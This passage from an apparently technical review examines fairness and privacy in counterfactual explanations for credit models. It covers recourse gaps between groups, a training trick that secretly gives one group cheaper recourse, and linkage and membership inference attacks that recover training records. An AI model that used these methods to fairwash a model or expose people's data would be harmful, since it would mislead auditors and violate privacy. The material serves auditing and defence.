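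Even group membership is in some doubt. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), German Credit records sex and marital status in a single variable, and the original documentation contains coding errors. Many fairness studies extracted sex from that variable anyway, so their two groups may not be men and women. A corrected version, South German Credit, has been available since 2019.

### Does the gap come from the model or the explanation method?

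The average worst-case gap was a quarter as large with Wachter's method as with prototype-guided search. Part of this difference may arise because methods that stay near real records usually recommend larger changes to everyone. But an explanation method can also create a gap itself.

Suppose a man and a woman both earn 40 thousand, and the approval threshold is 45 thousand. In the training data, the approved men earn 46, 50 and 60 thousand, and the only approved woman earns 60 thousand. A method that returns the nearest approved applicant of the same sex would require the man to earn 6 thousand more and the woman 20 thousand more, although both are 5 thousand below the threshold. This gap comes directly from the training data rather than through the model, so Artelt and Hammer's algorithm would not detect it.

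Cavus and Yardimci used five datasets, four of them about credit, to compare how the model and the explanation method affect the gap between groups. They trained three kinds of model and explained the models' rejections with three methods: NICE; What-If, which returns the nearest approved training example; and MOC, an evolutionary search that balances several goals. Across 3,357 counterfactuals, the average gap in distance differed significantly between explanation methods (p = 0.014) but not quite between kinds of model (p = 0.058). What-If put the largest extra burden on the disadvantaged group, while MOC came close to equality. They suggest that MOC does better because it does not depend on how many training examples lie nearby.

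They conclude that the explanation method causes most of the inequality. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, since the p-value of 0.058 is close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 and a test on five datasets can easily miss a real difference. They also record a gap as zero whenever it favours the disadvantaged group, so a result near zero may hide a gap in that direction.

An auditor can tell the two sources apart by measuring both each person's distance to the boundary and how much they are advised to change. In the example with one approved woman, the distances are equal and only the advice differs, so deleting records to move the boundary would be the wrong fix.

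### Would different labels have changed the decision?

The labels may be biased, for instance if past loan officers marked women as bad risks more readily than they did men. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, published in February 2026, tests how much one person's decision depends on such labels. It looks for a few labels that, if flipped before the network is retrained, would change its decision about that person. The training data with those labels flipped is called a counterfactual dataset.

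The search can't try every combination of labels, so it ranks them in two ways. The first ranking treats the network as a linear regression. The prediction for a person x is then a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = Σ_i z_i y_i, with z = x′(X′X)⁻¹X′

Flipping label y_i between 0 and 1 moves the prediction up or down by z_i, the weight of record i. For example, suppose a line through the origin is fitted to three records at 1, 2 and 3, with labels 0, 0 and 1. A person at 1.5 scores 0.32 and needs 0.5 for approval. Flipping the label at 1 raises the score only to 0.43, while flipping the label at 2 raises it to 0.54 and changes the decision. The record at 3 has the largest weight, but flipping its label would lower the score. A filter can exclude such records by allowing flips only among people from the same group and with the same outcome as the person being scored.

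The second ranking compares which hidden neurons in the trained network are active for each input. Training examples that activate nearly the same neurons as the person's data rank highest. The method averages the two rankings, flips the top-ranked label or labels, retrains and checks the decision. It repeats this until the decision changes or it reaches a limit, which the experiments set at about 0.1% of the training labels.

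On German Credit, the researchers could flip at most one of the 600 labels. They tried every eligible flip and found that a single flip could reverse the decision for 38 of 182 people. Their method found all 38, 20 of them on the first attempt, while random choice found 17 in the same number of attempts. On Adult, with 27,132 training examples and up to 28 flips allowed, the method changed the decision for 44 of 200 people and needed only one flip for seven of them. The figures for the larger datasets are lower bounds because nobody could check every combination.

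These results show that many decisions depend on very few labels, but not that those labels are biased, because flipping a label can reverse a decision even if the original label was correct. The experiments also fixed the random seed, so it is unclear how many of the same decisions would have changed if only the seed had changed. Testing this would help separate sensitivity to labels from the randomness in training described earlier.

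The study also concerns individual decisions and doesn't measure the cost of recourse. To study a gap between groups, the bank could compare how often men's and women's rejections depend on a few labels, then check those labels against the original files. But if loan officers were systematically harsher on women, far more than 0.1% of the labels may be wrong. The researchers say that choosing a realistic limit and filter requires social science expertise.

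### A model that hides cheaper recourse

Recourse can also look equal when it isn't. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained networks that appear to offer two groups equal recourse but let one group obtain a favourable decision with much smaller changes. To find these smaller changes, the model's owner adds a small fixed perturbation, δ, to the favoured group's records before searching for a counterfactual. In one illustration, δ changes a man's age by half a year.

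The first stage of training chooses a small δ that, when added to the records of rejected members of the favoured group, would bring them close to approval. The second stage keeps δ fixed and adjusts the network's weights so that it predicts accurately, the average gap between groups is small when the search starts from people's real records, and recourse requires only small changes when the search starts from the favoured group's altered records. This works because Wachter's method and similar searches can get stuck at a local minimum. The network learns a surface on which searches from the real records stop at counterfactuals that require large changes, while searches from the altered records find closer ones.

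On data about crime in American communities, Wachter's method gave an average recourse cost of 35.7 for predominantly Black communities and 35.3 for the rest. Adding δ lowered the cost for the rest to 1.8. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network. Across both datasets and four explanation methods, adding δ reduced that group's recourse cost by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1. The factor was only about 2 on German Credit, perhaps because the search there could change seven features instead of 99.

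Tracing the training examples would not expose this trick, because the data can be genuine, whereas poisoning aimed at a subgroup leaves false records that can be found. Adding random noise to each person's record before the search reduced the factor of 20 to 1.2, though the manipulated model's accuracy also fell to 75%. Using fewer features or a smaller network helped too. An auditor could also collect the advice the bank actually sent to customers, since the favoured group benefits only if the bank uses δ when it advises them.

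### Three ways to close a gap

The bank can change the training data, change how the model learns from it, or change the advice. Artelt and Hammer take the first approach by removing traced examples. The main drawbacks of removing them are lower accuracy and uncertainty about whether the benefit carries over to new applicants.

Other changes to the data can widen gaps between groups. Cavus and Yardimci found that weighting records differently to make decisions fairer raised the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121. They recommend preferential resampling, which duplicates or discards records near the boundary. It halved the difference between groups in how far past the threshold the recommended profiles ended up, but differences between the repairs on that measure were not statistically significant. On the Adult dataset, qualified women were about 0.92 times as likely as qualified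 men to receive the favourable prediction before preferential resampling, and 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely after it.

Retraining with a constraint acts on the boundary more directly. Gupta and colleagues minimise the model's prediction errors subject to a limit on the average gap:

minimise total loss, subject to |r(men) − r(women)| ≤ ε

Here r is the average distance of a group's rejected members from the boundary. Because a new boundary changes who gets rejected, the method calculates each round's gap from the previous round's rejections. Gupta and colleagues report smaller gaps with little loss of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues developed a training method to equalise distances. It also increases people's average distance from the boundary, so small changes in their data are less likely to flip a decision.

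A constraint on the gap can be met by making recourse harder for the better-off group. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore try to lower the burden itself. Their method, MISOB, repeatedly finds the cost of recourse for qualified people and gives those with high costs more weight in the next round of training:

weight of person i = 1 + αN · (burden of i / total burden)

With 1,000 people and α = 0.3, someone with 1% of the total burden gets a weight of 4. The method doesn't require data on anyone's sex or race during training. The table compares results for men and women on the Adult dataset, using Wachter's method. The alternative adjusts an ordinary model's decisions so that it approves qualified men and women at equal rates.

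| Training method | Accuracy | Social burden, worse-off group | Gap in burden | Qualified people approved, worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 1.29 | 0.04 | 32% |
| Equal approval of the qualified | 80% | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0% |
| MISOB | 82% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 55% |

The second row is a case of levelling down, since the reported approval rates for both groups are zero. MISOB widened the gap in burden, so someone who looked only at the gap would choose the ordinary model. But even the worse-off group had a lower burden under MISOB than either group had under ordinary training.

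The third approach keeps the model and equalises the explanations. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, proposed an early version that produces explanations of similar complexity for different groups. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, published in January, instead generate a short menu of changes, such as working more hours or gaining more education. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, adjusts the menu to meet two conditions:

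- Equal effectiveness requires that similar shares of each group can get a favourable decision from the menu.
- Equal choice of recourse requires that the same number of changes work for each group. In the experiments, a change counted if it worked for at least 60% of the group.

When the agent pursued both aims on the Adult dataset, 99% of one racial group and 100% of the other could obtain recourse. Equal choice alone was harder to achieve on an Alzheimer's disease dataset, where only about 61% of each sex could obtain recourse.

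It is unclear how much inequality the method removed. In a separate comparison on Adult, its advice worked for 97.9% of one group and 99.1% of the other, while DiCE and NICE found recourse for everyone. The difference in average distance between the groups was zero for the new method, but it was only 0.004 for DiCE and 0.014 for NICE. The new method recommended much smaller changes than either. Testing it on a model with a large gap between groups would better show whether it can close one.

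### Does equal advice hide an unfair model?

The main objection to equalising advice is that it doesn't change the model. Suppose the bank told all four rejected applicants in the first example to earn 20 thousand more. The advice would work for everyone and both gaps would be zero, but the bank would be telling the two men to earn far more than they need to, and the women would be no better off. An auditor who saw only the advice would miss that the women started much further from approval. This is a form of fairwashing, or making an unfair model look fair.

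Ezzeddine and colleagues reply that one should train a fair model first and then equalise its explanations. When they did this in their experiments, the groups differed by less than 10 percentage points on two standard measures of fair decisions. This only partly answers the objection, because those measures compare how often the model approves people or makes mistakes about them. The bank in the first example rejects half of each group and still leaves the women much further from the boundary.

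Equalising the advice makes most sense when the explanation method created the gap, as it did for the man and woman who both earned 40 thousand. The bank could tell each of them to earn at least 5 thousand more, without changing the model. When the distances themselves differ, the bank would have to change the model or help the disadvantaged group directly. It should also publish those distances alongside any equalised advice.

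## Can explanations reveal whose records a model was trained on?

An auditor can catch a manipulated model by collecting the advice a bank sends its customers. Someone else might use the same advice to learn about the people whose records trained the model. This is easiest when the explanation method returns real records, because the explanation then consists of somebody's personal details. Copying the model, or estimating facts about the training data as a whole, takes different methods.

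### When the explanation is somebody's record

Explanations leave out names, but a record can identify a person without one. Privacy researchers use the term quasi-identifiers for details such as age, sex and home town, which other people can often find out. Many people share each detail, but only one person may have a particular combination. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that zip code, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of US citizens.

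Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2023), in *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how a rejected applicant could exploit this with an "explanation linkage attack". In their example, Lisa is 21 and single, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000. The lender's explanation method picks the nearest approved customer from ten training records, and the lender tells Lisa that she would have got the loan if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Lisa applies these changes to her own details and gets the profile of a single 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. If she knows that Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp in the data, she learns Fiona's salary. She also learns that Fiona is single, because any feature the explanation left out must have the same value as her own.

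The attack relies on a strong assumption, that Lisa knows the quasi-identifiers of everyone in the training data. A voter list would give her the name of every 24-year-old woman in Antwerp, but it wouldn't show which had borrowed from this lender. Goethals and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. A prosecutor knows that a particular person is in the data and wants their private details, while a journalist only wants to prove that somebody can be identified. The prosecutor seems the more realistic threat, since people often know where a colleague or former partner has a loan.

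People's exposure also depends on how precise the known details are. In *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, Goethals (2024) counted, for six datasets, the people whose quasi-identifiers fit nobody else in the same dataset.

| Dataset | People | Quasi-identifiers | People with a unique combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 48,842 | 5, including age and marital status | 3% |
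| CMC (contraceptive choices) | 1,473 | 2: wife's age and number of children | 4% |
| Heart (heart disease) | 303 | 2: age and sex | 5% |
| Hospital (costs) | 8,160 | 5, including age group and zip code | 6% |
| Informs (income) | 5,000 | 5, including month and year of birth | 76% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 8, including age, job and property | 84% |

Hospital and Informs both have five quasi-identifiers, but an age group covers far more people than a month of birth. The figure for German Credit is high partly because its quasi-identifiers include facts a stranger would struggle to find out, such as how long someone has lived at their address.

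Methods that return a record unchanged, such as NICE(none) and FACE, are the most exposed to this attack. Other versions of NICE can also return the whole record, and when they copy nearly all of it, an attacker may be able to guess the rest.

An attacker who can submit made-up applications could collect records in bulk. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) set DiCE to return only training records and collected the results. Every record was real, and the only limit was that the attack missed people far from the other class, who were never returned as anyone's counterfactual. The researchers appear to have used the training records as queries, so an outsider submitting invented applications would probably recover fewer.

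An attacker can also test whether a particular person is in the training data. The attacker submits the person's details, receives several counterfactuals from the other class, and then submits each of those. Counterfactuals are usually close to the person they explain, so if the person's own record is in the data, it may well come back in the second round. Half of the people tested were in the training data, and the attack was right more than 60% of the time for three kinds of model and six versions of two datasets.

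The leak is serious even though the attack's accuracy was only 60%. DiCE could return a person's record only if the record was in the training data, and the researchers had removed duplicates, so a positive answer was always right. With no false alarms, an accuracy of 60% means that the attack correctly identified a fifth of the people in the training data.

### What an exact match proves

Babaei and colleagues counted how many training records exactly matched each counterfactual. They used Adult, Heloc, a version of Compas with 6,172 defendants, and ACS Income, a newer census dataset from which they kept the records of 199,665 people. The table gives the average number of matches per counterfactual.

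| Explanation method | Compas | Adult | ACS Income | Heloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, instance-based version | 3.45 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| NICE | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DiCE, perturbation-based version | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wachter's method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A higher count, as on Compas, can mean that each person is less exposed. Compas has only eight features, so many defendants have identical records, and a counterfactual that matches three or four of them doesn't reveal which one it came from. On ACS Income, by contrast, the instance-based version of DiCE nearly always returned a record that matched a single person.

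The Heloc figure of 0.81 is unexpectedly low, because this version of DiCE returns only training records, so every counterfactual should match at least one. The reported spread of 0.39 is consistent with 81% of the counterfactuals matching exactly one record and 19% matching none, so each match apparently pointed to a single customer. The missing matches may be due to rounding or to converting values between formats.

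The number of duplicates also depends on how much the dataset records about each person. Müssener and colleagues removed 3,848 duplicates from 30,162 complete census records. When they kept only the numeric features, the number of duplicates rose to 19,859, about two thirds of the data. A match on a few common values may even be a coincidence. A perturbation-based method could produce the profile of a young man with no previous convictions whether or not the training data included one.

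People who share a profile with others can still have private information revealed. If the data included three 24-year-old women in Antwerp and all three earned $60,000, Lisa would learn Fiona's salary without knowing which record was Fiona's. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) therefore reports two measures that are more informative than a count of matches. One is the share of counterfactuals that match exactly one record in a dataset an attacker might hold. The other is the share of groups with the same quasi-identifiers whose members all have the same private value.

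### How the distance to a counterfactual gives people away

A counterfactual that matches nobody may still help an attacker with membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data). Müssener and colleagues give the example of a heart disease study that recruited only people with particular conditions. Anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the study learns something about the neighbour's health.

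In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) use recourse to infer whether a person's record was in a model's training data. Their attacker has the person's details and the one counterfactual the lender gave that person. The attacker also knows how the lender trains its models and can get other data from the same population, but doesn't need to see the model's scores or know whether the person repaid.

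The attack relies on training's tendency to push the decision boundary away from each training example, since a model makes fewer errors on those examples when the boundary is far from them. If the bank's model copies the label of the nearest of its six original records, the boundary is at 45 thousand, so a new applicant with an income of 44 thousand needs 1 thousand more. If the training data had also included a rejected record for this applicant, the boundary would be at 47 thousand, halfway between that record and the approved one at 50 thousand, and the applicant would need 3 thousand more.

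The simplest version of the attack is a threshold test:

call the person a member if d(x, x′) ≥ τ

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the person and their counterfactual, τ is a cutoff, and a member is someone whose record was in the training data. With a cutoff of 2, the test gives the right answer for the applicant at 44 thousand in both cases. But it would classify somebody at 20 thousand as a member whether or not their record is in the data, since they are 25 away from the boundary either way. Many people are far from the boundary because the bank has good reason to reject them.

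A likelihood-ratio test deals with this by asking whether the distance is unusual for that particular person:

Λ = Pr(distance, if the person is a member) / Pr(distance, if the person is not a member)

Estimating the numerator would require training many models with each candidate's record included. Pawelczyk and colleagues avoid this by estimating only the denominator:

1. Draw new samples from the same population and train a model on each in the way the lender does. These are called shadow models.
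2. Find the candidate's counterfactual under every shadow model and take the logarithm of each distance.
3. Fit a bell curve to those logarithms. It describes the distances to expect if the candidate is not a member.
4. Call the candidate a member if the lender's real counterfactual is further away than, say, 99% of the curve. This should wrongly flag about 1% of non-members.

Suppose the shadow models give the applicant at 44 thousand a typical distance of 1, and the logarithms of the distances have a standard deviation of 0.5. The top 5% of distances then begin at about 2.3 and the top 1% at about 3.2. If the actual distance is 3, the attacker would call this applicant a member at a false positive rate of 5%, but not at 1%. For the person at 20 thousand, the shadow models would all give distances of around 25, so an actual distance of 25 would no longer count as evidence of membership.

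Step 4 of the printed algorithm has its labels reversed. In both the published paper and Pawelczyk and colleagues' 2022 preprint, it labels people with large distances as non-members. Elsewhere, both versions treat a large distance as a sign of membership, which is the only reading that fits the argument about the boundary.

With C-CHVAE, however, the attack worked only when the researchers reversed the rule and flagged unusually short distances. C-CHVAE's decoder also learned from the training data, and such networks tend to produce records closer to their training examples than to other people's records. A member's counterfactual may therefore be close to the member even though training has pushed the boundary away. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest this explanation without testing it separately. An attacker wouldn't need to know the reason, because they could try both rules on their own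 shadow models, whose members they know.

### What the early attacks achieved

Pawelczyk and colleagues took 10,000 records each from Adult, Heloc and a dataset about diabetic hospital patients. They trained the lender's neural network on half of each sample and gave the attacker the other half to train shadow models. The table shows the share of members that the likelihood-ratio test found when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. Guessing would find 1%. The number in brackets is the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

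| Dataset | Wachter's method | Growing Spheres | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.6% (0.499) | 1.0% (0.510) | 1.3% (0.507) |
| Heloc | 1.4% (0.583) | 3.7% (0.503) | 5.1% (0.679) |
| Diabetes | 1.1% (0.505) | 1.6% (0.505) | No recourse found |

The attack performed about as well as guessing on Adult and Diabetes. On Heloc, it found 5.1% of members with C-CHVAE, five times as many as guessing would. With Growing Spheres on Heloc, its AUC was almost exactly that of guessing, yet it identified 3.7% of members with few false alarms. Privacy researchers look at results at low false positive rates as well as averages because an average over everyone can hide a small group whom an attacker can identify fairly reliably.

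How much an attacker can conclude from being flagged depends on how many of the candidates were members to begin with. Suppose someone runs the Heloc attack with C-CHVAE on 10,000 people:

| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flagged people who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 255 | 50 | 84% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 51 | 90 | 36% |
| 100 (1%) | 5 | 99 | 5% |

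The experiments used equal numbers of members and non-members, and about five out of six people the attacker flagged were members. If only 1% of the candidates were members, about 19 out of 20 people flagged by the same attack would be non-members. For 90% of flagged people to be members in that case, the attack would have to flag members at about 890 times the rate it flags non-members. In the experiments, it flagged members at 5 times the rate.

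Someone who checks the names on a city's voter list is probably in the 1% case or worse. An employer who already suspects that an employee borrowed from this lender may be closer to the 50% case, but the attack would still miss about 95% of members. The DiCE attack with two rounds of queries, by contrast, produced no false alarms, so everyone it flagged would be a member even if members were very rare.

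### An attacker who sees only the counterfactuals

A lender could try to block these attacks by limiting the number of queries, so Babaei and colleagues studied an attacker who makes none. This attacker has counterfactuals that the lender gave to other people, along with 500 ordinary records from the same population. The attacker has no access to the model and doesn't know which explanation method the lender uses.

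The researchers noticed that such a collection resembles synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that a program generates to look like real ones. Membership inference attacks on synthetic data already existed, so they combined six types of them. Some give a candidate a high score if many of the artificial records are close by. Others also take into account how common people like the candidate are:

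score(x) = density of counterfactuals around x / density of ordinary records around x

One type of attack measures how dense counterfactuals are around a candidate record. If they are three times as dense as the population would suggest, something in the training data may be the cause. Another type trains a neural network to distinguish counterfactuals from ordinary records, then checks which of the two it classifies the candidate as. Babaei and colleagues combined the attacks' scores because an attacker would not know in advance which attack suited the lender's method.

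They trained each model on 60% of a dataset and generated counterfactuals for people in a separate 20%. They then tested whether the attack could distinguish members from an equal number of non-members drawn from the remaining 20%. The attack used up to 10,000 counterfactuals, but only 1,995 were available for Heloc and 1,443 for Compas. The table gives the attack's average AUC over five runs, followed in brackets by the AUC of the earlier distance attack, which does need access to the lender's explanations.

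| Dataset | NICE | DiCE, instance-based | DiCE, perturbation-based | Wachter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 0.615 (0.496) | 0.624 (0.495) | 0.602 (0.652) | 0.694 (0.572) |
| Heloc | 0.515 (0.482) | 0.534 (0.481) | 0.491 (0.471) | 0.495 (0.472) |
| Adult | 0.514 (0.497) | 0.509 (0.495) | 0.512 (0.490) | 0.513 (0.487) |
| ACS Income | 0.511 (0.506) | 0.510 (0.497) | 0.505 (0.504) | 0.513 (0.496) |

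On Adult and ACS Income, the new attack is hard to distinguish from guessing. Its highest AUC on either dataset is 0.514. With 500 members and 500 non-members, the AUC of a useless attack would typically vary by about 0.018 from run to run, and the average of five independent runs would vary by about 0.008. In one test on ACS Income, giving the attacker 10,000 counterfactuals instead of 500 raised the AUC only from 0.505 to 0.506.

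Babaei and colleagues emphasise that their attack beat the distance attack in nearly every setting, by 26% (0.624 against 0.495) for the instance-based version of DiCE on Compas, where the distance attack did no better than chance. They also describe the distance attack with its rule reversed, as in the printed algorithm, so that large distances indicate non-members. If they ran it that way, an attack that should have scored 0.53 would have scored 0.47. This might explain why the distance attack fell below 0.5 in 12 of the 16 settings, including all four on Heloc, where it had originally scored 0.583 with Wachter's method. The models were also different, so the reversed rule is only one possible explanation.

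### Do methods that use real records leak more?

Babaei and colleagues conclude that instance-based methods leak the most and that both attacks do little better than guessing on perturbation-based ones. The AUCs support this only on Heloc. The highest AUC in the table, 0.694, is for Wachter's perturbation-based method on Compas.

The way they chose the non-members may account for that result. They removed any non-member whose details exactly matched a training record, which seems reasonable because no attack could tell two identical records apart. Many Compas defendants share a profile with others, though, so removing the matches leaves non-members with unusually rare profiles, while the members still include plenty of common ones. If half of the members had a common profile and none of the remaining non-members did, someone who called everyone with a common profile a member would achieve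 an AUC of 0.75 without knowing anything about the training data.

Wachter's method would have given the attacker a good guide to which profiles were common. Its Compas counterfactuals were on average only 0.014 away from the people who had asked for explanations, compared with 0.19 to 0.82 for the other three methods. The collection of counterfactuals was therefore almost a copy of those people's details, and the researchers had kept them out of the training data. An attacker should be able to learn a lot from it about defendants in general, but little about which of them the model had trained on. The 500 ordinary records seem to have gone through the same filter as the non-members, which would make common profiles stand out even more.

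The AUC of 0.694 is therefore probably not good evidence that Wachter's method leaks. But Compas is the smallest of the four datasets, so some of the leak may be real. The filter may also have inflated the other Compas figures. A simple control would be to run the attack on the original details of the 1,443 people instead of their counterfactuals. If the AUC stayed near 0.69, the explanations could not be the cause.

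Results at low false positive rates give the claim about instance-based methods more support. On Heloc, the combined attack found 4.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1% with the instance-based version of DiCE, and 0.9% with either perturbation-based method. On Adult, one of the simplest component attacks, which scores people by their closeness to the counterfactuals, did much better than the combination:

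| Explanation method (Adult) | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| DiCE, instance-based | 8.2% |
| NICE | 5.7% |
| DiCE, perturbation-based | 3.0% |
| Wachter's method | 1.9% |

We would expect this order if the attack identifies members because their records appear in the collection, unchanged or nearly so. The AUC for the first row was still only 0.547, since the attack learned little about members whose records the method never returned. So an instance-based method may expose some people completely while most of the others remain fairly safe.

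### What raises the risk

Small datasets and large numbers of features increase the risk for the same reason. In a linear regression, the leverages of all the training examples add up to the number of features, so the average leverage is the number of features divided by the number of examples. If a bank trains a model with 10 features on 10,000 customers, the average leverage is 0.001, and the prediction for a typical customer would be almost the same without their record. With 1,000 features and 5,000 customers, the average is 0.2. The model's error on a typical customer would then be 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as large if their record had been left out, a difference that an attacker could try to detect.

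Pawelczyk and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained logistic regressions on 5,000 artificial records. With 100 features, the model was almost as accurate on new records (95.1%) as on its training records (95.7%). With 7,000 features, its accuracy was 87.2% on new records and 97.6% on training records. As the number of features grew, members lay further from the boundary relative to non-members, and the distance attacks worked better. In some of these tests, they beat established attacks that use the model's error on each person, which an applicant would not normally know.

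A gap like the one between 87.2% and 97.6% is a sign of overfitting, meaning the model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for other people. Overfitting alone was not enough for the attacks to succeed. In the experiments with neural networks on artificial data, every network classified all its training examples correctly, but making the network larger greatly improved the likelihood-ratio attack with 150 features and made no difference with 50.

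The real datasets fit this account less neatly:

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Highest AUC of the likelihood-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 13 | 98% | 81% | 0.510 |
| Heloc | 23 | 100% | 67% | 0.679 |
| Diabetes | 42 | 91% | 53% | 0.505 |

The attack barely beat guessing on Diabetes, even though that dataset had the most features and the widest gap in accuracy, which should have made it the easiest target. Part of the reason may be that C-CHVAE, which leaked the most on Heloc, found no recourse on Diabetes. Pawelczyk and colleagues also note that searches for counterfactuals on neural networks may not find the nearest one, in which case the distance is a poor guide to where the boundary is. A lender therefore can't judge the risk from the number of features and accuracy figures alone, and would do better to run the attacks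 on its own system.

Such a test should measure risk for individual people as well as on average. Babaei and colleagues found that their attack was more successful for people near the decision boundary, which they measured by the model's confidence. People with atypical records may also be at greater risk, because their leverage is high and the model's output for them would be different if it had been trained without their record. Even then, as Babaei and colleagues stress, a failed attack doesn't prove that the data is safe, since a better attack may exist.

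A lender can change how close its explanations are to real records more easily than it can change the other conditions, because it can switch explanation methods without retraining its model. But advice close to real customers' records was also the most likely to keep working when lenders replaced their models. If a lender moves its advice away from those records to protect customers' privacy, the advice may stop working sooner for applicants.

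## Can recourse be offered without exposing the training data?

Moving advice away from real records makes some attacks harder, but a lender can't test its explanations against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that also covers those attacks. It adds randomness to a calculation so that no single record has much effect on the result.

### What differential privacy guarantees

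Take two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes a particular customer's record. A procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(output in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε · Pr(output in S, without the record)

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. At ε = 0.1, including the record can make any given letter from the bank at most 11% more likely. At ε = 5, it can make a letter 148 times as likely.

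Pawelczyk and colleagues use this to limit membership inference. They measure an attack by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that it classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. If the whole procedure that produces recourse is differentially private, every attack obeys

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^−ε)/2

To see why, suppose an attacker answers "member" for a share t of members and a share f of non-members. The guarantee requires f ≥ e^−ε · t, so t − f is at most 1 − e^−ε. The bound follows because balanced accuracy is (t + 1 − f)/2. The guarantee also applies to the answer "non-member", so 1 − t ≥ e^−ε · (1 − f). Adding the two inequalities gives a stricter limit on balanced accuracy of 1/(1 + e^−ε).

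| ε | Limit on balanced accuracy | Stricter limit | Most members an attacker could find at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 99% |

At ε = 0.1, no attack can do much better than guessing, but at ε = 5 the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The best attack on Heloc identified 5.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and ruling out a result like that requires an ε below ln 5.1, or about 1.6. These limits are worst cases, so real attacks on a system with ε = 5 may still fail, but a lender that chooses this value has little guarantee that they will.

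### Private training and private explanations

A lender can add the randomness when it trains the model or when it writes each explanation. Suppose the bank again sets its threshold midway between its two class averages, and caps recorded incomes at £150,000. With three customers in each class, replacing one income can move the threshold by up to £25,000. The standard remedy adds random noise with a typical size of £25,000/ε, which would make the threshold useless at ε = 1. With 1,000 customers in each class, the typical noise at ε = 1 is only about £75.

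Once the bank has a differentially private threshold, it can write any number of letters telling applicants how far below it they are. By the post-processing property, calculations on a differentially private result stay private as long as they don't use the training data again. If the bank instead added fresh noise to each letter, the privacy losses would add up, so ten letters at ε = 0.1 each would have a combined ε of 1.

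Post-processing covers an explanation method that sees only the private model, but not one that also looks up raw records. Suppose the bank sends Lisa the record of a 24-year-old in Antwerp who earns $60,000. If that record were not in the data, the probability of this letter would be zero, and e^ε times zero is still zero. A method that returns real records therefore cannot satisfy differential privacy for any ε, even if the model's training was perfectly private. Wachter's method also uses median absolute deviations from the data, so the bank would have to compute those privately too, or take them from public statistics.

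### Do counterfactuals undo private training?

*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, February 2026) tested a privately trained network whose counterfactuals came from NICE, an explanation method that reads the raw training data. The private training capped each record's effect on every gradient step and added noise to the step. One dataset had 14,980 brain-wave (EEG) readings, and the network predicted whether the person's eyes were open. The other had 20,000 records of Wi-Fi signals, and the network predicted which building they came from.

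The attacker could submit records and see the model's probabilities for them, and in half of the tests also saw NICE's counterfactuals. The attacker used these outputs to train shadow models and then trained a classifier to tell members of the training data from non-members.

| ε | EEG: model accuracy | EEG: attack accuracy without and with counterfactuals | Wi-Fi: model accuracy | Wi-Fi: attack accuracy without and with counterfactuals |
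|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 26%, 43% | 40% | 37%, 48% |
| 3 | 87% | 27%, 79% | 75% | 44%, 70% |
| 5 | 88% | 38%, 74% | 81% | 61%, 74% |
| 10 | 90% | 57%, 68% | 86% | 65%, 70% |
| No privacy | 96% | 58%, 77% | 100% | Not stated |

Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can substantially weaken the protection provided by differentially private training. On the EEG data, the attack with counterfactuals was slightly more accurate against a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 3 than against one trained without it.

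This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when the recourse procedure as a whole is private. The tested system doesn't meet that condition, because NICE reads the raw records. Even if the theorem did apply, counterfactuals could still improve attacks up to its limit, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.98 at ε = 3.

The rise in accuracy may also exaggerate what the attacker learned. Reversing the answers of an attack that is right only 26% of the time would make it right 74% of the time, so the low score may mean that the test contained many more members than non-members. The paper doesn't state the mix, but the researchers trained each model on 45% of the data and held back 10% for validation. If they tested the attack on those two groups, 82% of the records were members, and answering "member" every time would have been more accurate than every attack in the table.

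The attack's precision supports this reading. The reported accuracy and recall are always identical, which suggests that the software averaged each measure over both classes, weighted by class size. Random guessing would then give a precision of 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70, however often the guess is "member". On the EEG data, precision stayed between 67% and 71% while accuracy ranged from 26% to 79%. In another test, the model trained on only 77% of its share of the data. The same calculation gives 0.65 for that test, close to the reported precision of 64–65%. The counterfactuals may therefore have mainly made the attack answer "member" more often.

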